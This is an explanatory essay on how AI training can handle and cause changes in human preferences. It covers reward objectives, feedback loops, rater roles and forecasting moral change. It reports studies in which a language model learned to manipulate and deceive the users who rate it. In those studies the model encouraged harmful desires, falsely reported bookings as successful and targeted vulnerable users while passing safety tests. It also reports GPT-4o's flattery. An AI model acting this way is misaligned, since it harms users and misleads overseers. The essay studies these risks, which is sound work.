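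It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose a developer trains a recommender to choose whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, deploys it, retrains the predictor on the results and repeats. The system chooses one recommendation at a time, but its predictions include the effects of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that chose each reply by the predicted chance that the user would return the next week could acquire a horizon of at least a week through retraining, even if nobody set one.

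### Eight objectives

Since no horizon removes every incentive for influence, Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose evaluation should count.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it can reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, for that step | Any change that leads to higher ratings later | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist when the horizon is three steps or more |
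| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Any change that makes her approve of what happened | Influences Bob even with a horizon of one step, because earlier objections do not count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Keeping her as she was, or changing her if her first goals require it | Locks in early preferences; makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Changes favoured by those evaluations | Still makes Derek a poet; cannot aim to improve on how she would have developed alone |
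| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but only among policies that leave her evaluations to develop as they would without the system | None | Often permits only inaction; rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the current step only | Influence that pays at once | Chooses clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer picks as correct | Whatever that evaluation favours, even a change away from it | Someone has to decide which evaluation is correct |
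| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, each compared with inaction | Only influence that is at least as good as inaction by every evaluation | May permit only inaction |

Ordinary RLHF has features of two of these. It resembles final reward because raters judge a response after reading it, so if the response changes a rater's view, she judges it by her new view. It also resembles myopic reward because training considers one response at a time and ignores later conversations. In the painkiller case, a confident tone might persuade a rater that warnings are unnecessary just before she chooses between the two answers. Training would then reinforce the tone, even though nobody planned to change her view and the horizon is a single response.

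Carroll and colleagues doubt that a developer could find what a person truly wants, though the privileged objective might seem to solve everything if one could. One version of this objective is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The developer would need either a method that removes every bias from ordinary feedback or a person who gives unbiased feedback, and Carroll and colleagues see no prospect of either. Until one exists, learned preferences will at least appear to change.

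ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It uses an inaction policy, π_noop, as a baseline. Writing EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π as evaluated by R_θ, a policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better by one evaluation and at least as good by all the rest. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate being stuck as the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore lets the system encourage either career. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because over three steps natural Bob rates constant conspiracy content at −300 and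 doing nothing at 30.

### How much the examples prove

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Simple examples are enough to establish part of this conclusion. Derek's case, even if it is unrealistic, disproves the claim that serving initial preferences never creates a reason to change them. But the examples don't show how often such cases arise or how much harm they do, and the researchers chose the reward values themselves.

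The case against real-time reward is especially sensitive to those values. Suppose the developer uses preference comparisons to learn separate rewards for natural Bob and influenced Bob. Adding 200 to both of natural Bob's rewards would fit his comparisons equally well, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its predictions. In his natural state, showing the content would then earn 100 and doing nothing would earn 210. Over three steps, doing nothing would earn 630 and always showing the content would earn 300, so the system would leave Bob alone.

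This still leaves a problem with the real-time objective, because for a system trained on comparisons, whether to influence Bob could depend on a constant that the data do not determine. Asking people for absolute ratings would remove the arbitrary constant but give them a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could exaggerate his dislike to protect himself from influence, and influenced Bob could exaggerate in response. ParetoUD avoids the difficulty because it compares policies only within one evaluation at a time.

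Diana is the hardest example for anyone who wants a general rule. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. Once energised, she wants the nudges, including at times when she is tired. The rewards and transitions in her case are the same as in Bob's. Many people would say the system should nudge Diana and should not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but a rule based only on rewards and transitions has to treat the two cases alike. One could object that this description leaves out what matters, such as whether a person changed through exercise or through false claims. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete, but think developers will rarely manage to include everything relevant.

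A DR-MDP leaves out the person's opinion of the change itself, among other things. Its reward functions evaluate the system's actions and their effects on the outside world, but they can't directly evaluate a move from one cognitive state to another. Alice might be happy for her assistant to change her mind with new medical evidence but not with reassurance. The researchers say that letting people express such preferences about influence could help capture autonomy and legitimacy. It might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, though the developer would still have to decide whether to use the person's opinion from before the change or after it.

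Expressing alignment as a single utility function still allows a wide range of objectives, because U(ξ) can depend on the entire history, including what the person wanted at each point and whether the system asked her permission. Two of the eight objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, do not strictly fit this form because they compare a whole policy with inaction instead of scoring each history separately. They are also the two that err towards caution, so giving up the single score does not remove the trade-off. But the paper does not prove that every possible objective must fail, and the researchers say only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

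How cautious ParetoUD would be in practice depends on which actions are available and which cognitive states are reachable. Bob's and Diana's systems have only two actions. Suppose Diana's trainer could also ask whether she would like a reminder tomorrow, and that asking scores 12 when she is tired and −50 when she is energised (invented figures). Both are better than the 10 and −100 for doing nothing, so ParetoUD would no longer recommend inaction. Adding cognitive states has the opposite effect. If some sequence of messages could make Diana suspicious of all technology, that state would count as reachable, and her preferences in it could rule out everything but inaction, even if the trainer would never send those messages.

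Inaction is hard to define for a chatbot, which has to give some reply. Even refusing to answer a medical question may change what the user believes about the risk. In the clickbait example, the researchers treat ordinary news as the inactive choice and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict remains even with full knowledge. They are somewhat reassured that people often help friends whose wishes change, in ways everyone accepts, without a theory of what is optimal.

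### Where discounting old feedback fits

Son and colleagues place NS-DPO, their method for giving recent comparisons more weight, closest to two of the eight objectives. It resembles privileged reward because it treats current preferences as the most important. It also resembles initial reward because the developer trains the model once on past data, so users get a fixed model fitted to what people wanted before its release.

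Both comparisons reveal choices that the training loss leaves implicit. Giving priority to present preferences is a decision about whose evaluation counts, and the method does not check how those preferences came about. Suppose the fall from 80% to 30% in the painkiller example happened because the chatbot's confident answers had made people less careful. Discounting would then make the system quicker to follow a change that it had itself caused.

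Son and colleagues study a fixed dataset in which the model has no effect on later preferences, so their experiments do not test what happens when a model changes the preferences it is trained on. This could happen if a developer released the model, collected feedback from its users and applied the method again.

### Systems that learn to influence simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit the people who rate it. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users in four settings.

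| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking travel | No mention of an error in the booking tool | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards the choice |
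| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most users give sensible ratings and a small minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its average behaviour therefore looked good, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no increase in either.

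The team tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Using another AI model to filter out problematic conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments, on a model from 2024, show that training can teach a model to exploit an incentive to influence users, but not that it changes what real people want. In the therapy and politics settings, the users already had the desire or opinion and the model learned to go along with it. Only the advice setting resembles Bob's situation, because there the model steered undecided users towards an experience that raised their later ratings. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. The vulnerable users were also easy to spot, because the researchers had these users' background descriptions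 written to suggest gullibility or dependence on the chatbot.

### From influence to a feedback loop

There is more direct evidence that language models can change people's opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people's views shifted after they wrote with a model, searched with one or talked to one. It notes that this research mostly measures influence in one direction, from model to person. For a feedback loop, the changed opinions must also enter the next model's training data and change that model, which must then shift people's opinions further. Some experiments have found that people and AI systems can amplify each other's biases, but in artificial tasks such as sorting images into two classes.

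Qiu and colleagues propose that such a loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of her own. The system combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the broadcast already includes her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The system then includes her increased confidence in its next broadcast.

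Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Confidence that travels from the system to the people and back is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The population fails to reach the truth, with probability 1, if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so each echo is a quarter as strong as the one before, and new measurements eventually outweigh the echoes. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so the echoes grow exponentially. The evidence from new measurements grows only linearly, so early errors become permanent.

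Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns independently of its users. It applies most naturally to questions with a true answer. Medical advice may have no correct level of caution that a population could get wrong, but a developer who treats users' feedback as independent of the chatbot would still make the same double-counting mistake.

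The researchers next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each assigned an opinion from an online debating forum. Another copy acted as an expert that summarised everyone's opinions, and the 100 agents updated theirs after consulting it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The result was the same across eight runs. However, the researchers set how much the agents trusted the expert, and people might not defer to it in the same way.

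Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT on a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if a loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

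On their main measure, it did so after all three updates they could test. But overall, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity, the date and other factors, updates were associated with lower variety on all six of their measures. The association was statistically significant on only two, which did not include their main measure (p = 0.07).

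Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occur. A new version might be better at some tasks than others, which would change what people ask about without changing what they believe. Its style alone might also narrow people's interests. That would be real influence, but it could happen without the new version having learned anything from users whom an earlier version had changed. The data do not include the feedback used to train each version, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish these explanations from a loop.

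Companies already do some of what could create a feedback loop between a model and its users' preferences. Nie and colleagues, for example, repeatedly retrained their social chat model on conversations with its users. This retraining alone does not show that the model changed what its users wanted, or that any such change affected later versions.

A developer could test for a complete loop with two randomised experiments. In the first, half of a group of new users, chosen at random, talk to the current chatbot for several months and the other half do not. Both halves then judge the same pairs of cautious and direct medical answers. If 60% of the first half preferred the direct answers, compared with 45% of the second, this would be good evidence that the chatbot had influenced their preferences, provided that similar numbers dropped out of each half.

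The developer then trains a reward model on each half's judgments, and a policy on each reward model. If β is 0.5 and the starting model gives each answer half the time, the first policy would give the direct answer 69% of the time and the second 40%. In the second experiment, the developer randomly assigns new users to one of the two policies, and they later judge the same pairs of answers. If those who used the first policy come to prefer direct answers more than those who used the second, the chatbot's influence on its training data has in turn changed its users' preferences.

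## Which changes of mind should count

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed what people want, but the developer still has to decide whether to train on the new preferences. The developer faces the same decision when people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Alice, in the last section's example, told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then told it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could follow her latest judgment, her earlier commitment, an average of her preferences over time, the judgment she would reach after reflection, or a forecast of her future views.

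### Alice's request under five targets

If the assistant follows Alice's latest judgment, it orders the food. The best argument for this is that she runs her own life and may know things today that she didn't know when she gave the instruction. Tomašev and colleagues point out that personalised assistants already work this way, because they aim to satisfy whatever preferences they currently infer. But then Alice can never get the help she asked for, since she gave the instruction because she expected to make requests like this one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also points out that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they want.

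If the assistant follows Alice's earlier commitment, it refuses. Her instruction was about her own future requests, so it has a stronger claim than an ordinary old preference, such as having liked salad last year. But she may have good reason to withdraw it. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argues that a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections that vary in strength, and that past commitments bind a later self less when those connections are weak. On this view, Alice's instruction binds her strongly the next day, but less so after ten years in which her beliefs and character have changed. This supports discounting old preferences by how much the person has changed, which the date of a label measures only roughly.

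An average gives every version of Alice a say. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers decisions that change a person's values, such as becoming a parent. He argues that someone facing such a decision should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and use a weighted average of their values. Suppose the earlier Alice rates a healthy meal at 10 and fast food at −20, while the present Alice rates them at −5 and 10. If the earlier Alice has a weight of w and the present one has the rest, fast food comes out ahead when

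$$-20w + 10(1-w) > 10w - 5(1-w)$$

which is true when w is below one third. If the present Alice's ratings were twice as large, the threshold would be one half. So the answer depends on the weights and on how the developer puts the two sets of ratings on one scale. Preference comparisons don't settle the scale, because they show how consistently a person chooses, and people can be consistent about things that hardly matter to them. Pettigrew's argument is also about what a person should choose for herself. A company that sets the weights for Alice needs a separate argument for its right to do so.

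The judgment after reflection is what Alice would want if she had the relevant facts and time to think. Using this standard has the advantage that a passing craving can be treated differently from good news about her health. But the assistant can't observe this judgment, and someone has to decide what counts as reflection. Asking her afterwards may not reveal it either. Pettigrew discusses an objection that Paul and Sunstein made to a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people towards one option. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge only because it changed them. Similarly, Alice could approve of months of soothing reassurance only because it changed her values.

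A cooling-off period is a practical compromise. The assistant could let Alice cancel her instruction at any time, but the change would take effect the next day. Most cravings would pass by then, while most considered changes of mind would last. The delay would not help if months of reassurance had changed her mind, and it would hold her up even when she had a good reason to cancel.

A forecast could support either answer. If Alice's requests have been getting steadily less healthy, it may predict that she will soon give up the diet. If people who make such commitments usually return to them, it may predict that she will be glad the assistant refused. Targeting predicted preferences is attractive because it avoids holding people to views they are about to abandon. But a prediction of what Alice will think is not evidence that she will be right, and an assistant that acts on the prediction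 can help make it come true.

The table shows how the assistant might respond if Alice had changed her mind for three different reasons.

| Target | She is hungry after a long shift | Her doctor says she can relax the diet | The assistant has soothed her worries for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest judgment | Order | Order | Order |
| Earlier commitment | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Average over time | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
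| Judgment after reflection | Probably refuse | Order | Unclear, since the reassurance may affect her reflection too |
| Forecast | Order if the craving looks likely to become a habit | Order | Probably order |

With fixed ratings and weights, the first three targets give the same answer no matter why Alice changed her mind, because they use only what she wanted and when. If the reason matters, the developer needs to know why people changed their minds as well as how.

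### Good and bad reasons to change

*Moral Change or Noise?* proposes that AI systems follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection or experience, and ignore those that come from fatigue, lapses of attention or cognitive bias. The systems would also ignore changes that come from how a question is framed. The researchers suggest giving recent choices more weight when a change is legitimate and correcting for noise when people are merely inconsistent. They argue that users will lose trust in a system that doesn't keep up with legitimate changes.

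This works well when Alice's doctor gives her good news or when she is hungry, but other cases are harder to sort. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew notes that values can change because of outside forces, from within, or with no trigger. Knowing the source of a change isn't enough to decide whether to follow it. A doctor's advice, which comes from outside, is a better reason to change the order than a craving, which comes from within.

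Information can also mislead. The assistant could wear down Alice's resolve with true stories about people who ate fast food and lived to ninety. And fatigue is sometimes relevant. A nurse who uses a chatbot at the end of night shifts may want shorter answers when she is tired, so her tired judgments are the best guide to what she needs then. One way to handle such cases is to ask whether the person would still accept the change if she knew what caused it. The nurse probably would, and Alice might not if she learned how the assistant had picked its stories. But this test relies on a judgment after reflection, so it has the same practical problems.

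Even when everyone agrees on which reasons are good, the data may not show which one was at work. The participants in the kidney study who came to use fewer features, for example, may have been tired or may have settled their view. Adding attention to the simple scoring model that the researchers used shows why choices fit both explanations:

$$r(A)-r(B) = \sum_F \alpha_F\,\beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

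Here A_F and B_F are the two patients' values for feature F, β_F is how much the feature matters to the participant, and α_F is how much attention she pays to it, from 0 to 1. Her choices depend only on the product α_F β_F. Suppose the product for drinking falls from 1 to 0. Either she has stopped reading that line, so α is 0 and β is still 1, or she has decided that drinking is irrelevant, so β is 0 and α is still 1. Both explanations predict the same answer to every comparison, so more comparisons of this kind wouldn't distinguish them. But the developer should use her earlier choices if she stopped reading because she was tired, and her later ones if she had settled on the view that drinking is irrelevant.

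It might help to have participants compare two patients who differ only in how much they drank. Even a tired participant would have just one line to read, so she should pay attention to it again and favour the lighter drinker. Someone who had decided that drinking was irrelevant should pick each patient about half the time, although she might still use drinking to break a tie. For participants whose rules stayed complicated and answers stayed unstable, the researchers suggest either presenting more cases until a settled preference forms, or following the current preference and pointing out the inconsistencies. The second approach would suit Alice's assistant, which could remind her of the instruction before asking what she wants to do.

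### What the raters are there to do

Developers also need to decide why raters' judgments matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, which gives the developer a reason to act on their decision even if the developer disagrees with it.

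The InstructGPT team used raters in the extension role, since it said it was aligning the model to its own preferences and favoured raters who agreed with it. Coyne's example of the evidence role is a 2022 Anthropic project that let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In the authority role, raters act as a kind of mini-legislature. Coyne thinks this requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the public, and probably that the developer agree to be bound by the result.

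Coyne says little about drift, but each role implies a different response to it.

| Role | If verdicts change under the same guidelines | If the developer revises the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Compare the verdicts with the designers' own and retrain raters who have moved away from them | Relabel the affected comparisons at once |
| Evidence about facts | Find out whether raters have learned something that shows the old labels to be wrong | Keep whichever version produces more accurate verdicts |
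| Evidence about a community's views | Give recent labels more weight, provided that raters still represent the community | Have raters judge some comparisons under each version to measure the effect of the wording |
| Authority | Replace the old decision with the new one | Get the raters' group to approve any revision that changes what it is deciding |

Gradual discounting best suits the third row, where the developer is estimating something that may change a little each month. When designers revise a rule, the old labels become wrong on the day the new rule takes effect, so they should be dropped then rather than gradually discounted. A correct label about a safe dose doesn't become less correct with age, but a new clinical trial could make thousands of old labels worthless.

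A single verdict can involve questions that call for different roles. Coyne treats the accuracy of advice about medication doses as a matter of evidence, and style mainly as the designers' choice. Suppose a developer issues new guidelines instructing raters to penalise needless caution, and the share who prefer the cautious painkiller answer falls from 70% to 40%. The developer is entitled to choose a less anxious tone, but its guidelines can't make a warning about mixing painkillers and wine medically unnecessary. A choice between two answers combines both questions, so Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on each quality, with raters and instructions suited to it. This leaves open how to combine the results. Coyne replies that any training method has to weigh values against one another, and that developers can use the same three roles to decide who should set the weights.

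The roles also matter for accountability. Coyne warns that a company could claim to follow independent raters while keeping control by choosing and instructing them, and so appear to share responsibility for harms that are still its own. A developer would be doing this if it rewrote the guidelines and, when the raters' verdicts changed, announced that the public now wanted blunter medical advice.

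### Asking again later

People usually judge a chatbot's answer before they have acted on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a way to collect later judgments. Eight regular chatbot users installed a browser extension for two weeks. When they talked to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, the extension asked them to rate the response on five-point scales. It asked again when they opened an email that was on the same topic and shared enough words with the conversation, because they might have acted on the advice by then. The extension recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework. Users rated 71 of them both times, on average 44 hours apart.

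| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Opinions of the responses generally got worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The p-values look too high for the counts. If the test had treated every pair of ratings as independent, 29 changes in one direction and none in the other would give a p-value far below 0.001. The reported 0.068 is what the usual approximation gives for only four changes, all in the same direction. The researchers probably averaged each participant's ratings before testing. That would be sensible, because one person's ratings are not independent, but each result would then be based on at most eight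 people. With five independent tests, there is also a 23% chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 if nothing had changed.

Some participants had good reasons for their revisions. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. But the study had no comparison group that rated responses again without a related email, so it cannot show that acting on the advice caused the changes. If the first ratings were near the top of the scale, random variation would also lower more of them than it raised. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from hindsight bias or changed expectations.

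The study also measured ratings of single responses, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. If people came to trust every response a little less, their choices between responses might not change. To find out whether later feedback would train a different chatbot, researchers would need to have people compare two responses immediately and again after acting on one. Even then, people would know the outcome of only the response they acted on.

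In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

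OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such problems even when user tests looked good.

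This is good evidence that immediate approval can miss serious faults. It is weaker evidence about changes of mind, because OpenAI does not report that the users who liked the responses later thought worse of them. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training without the new reward. In Coyne's terms, it treated user ratings as evidence, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". If it had treated the ratings as having authority, users' approval would have been a reason to keep the update.

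OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But it would miss cases like Alice's, because she stayed satisfied after her assistant talked her out of her worries. A measure of how well the advice worked, such as whether her health improved, would be harder for the assistant to influence in this way, although someone would still have to decide which outcomes matter.

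### Forecasting moral change

The case for anticipating future opinion instead of following current opinion is strongest for moral views. A system that followed public opinion in a society that accepted slavery would have helped keep slavery in place. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore want AI systems to learn from past changes in moral views to predict later ones. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and used it to train two versions of Meta's Llama 3 for each century, as stand-ins for the people of the time. A questionnaire with 19 dimensions measures each model's values.

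They then set three tasks: following values as they change, predicting later values, and guiding a simulated population whose values the AI system can influence. Some methods simply retrained on each new century's preferences, while others trained on a forecast. A straight-line forecast extends the latest change by one more step:

$$\tilde{p}_{n+1} = p_n + (p_n - p_{n-1}) = 2p_n - p_{n-1}$$

Here p_n is the share preferring A in period n. If the share preferring the cautious painkiller answer falls from 70% to 40%, the forecast is 10%. If it falls from 80% to 30%, the forecast is −20%, which is impossible. Such forecasts also magnify noise. In the earlier example of a steady 55% preference for A, with 100 labels a round, the forecast has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 5 for the newest round alone. It would wrongly predict a majority for B about a third of the time.

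The results were mixed. On the prediction task with DPO, retraining without a forecast scored 31.7 and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. With RLHF, forecasting scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3. Across the three tasks and two training methods, forecasting had the best score in three of the six combinations, each time with the more elaborate of the two forecasting methods. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

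The models are also weak stand-ins for past populations. Each began as a modern language model, and the researchers report that they reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Almost all the documents are in English, and about two thirds of the text by length comes from a collection of legal documents, so the models may have learned more about what lawyers and judges wrote than about what most people valued. Each step covers a century, which leaves at most nine points to learn a pattern from.

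The main difficulty would remain even with a better archive, because the prediction task gives higher scores to systems whose values are closer to those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about which direction counts as progress, so a system could earn a high score by correctly predicting that people would become crueller. Developers who wanted to aim at future values would still have to judge whether the predicted change was an improvement.
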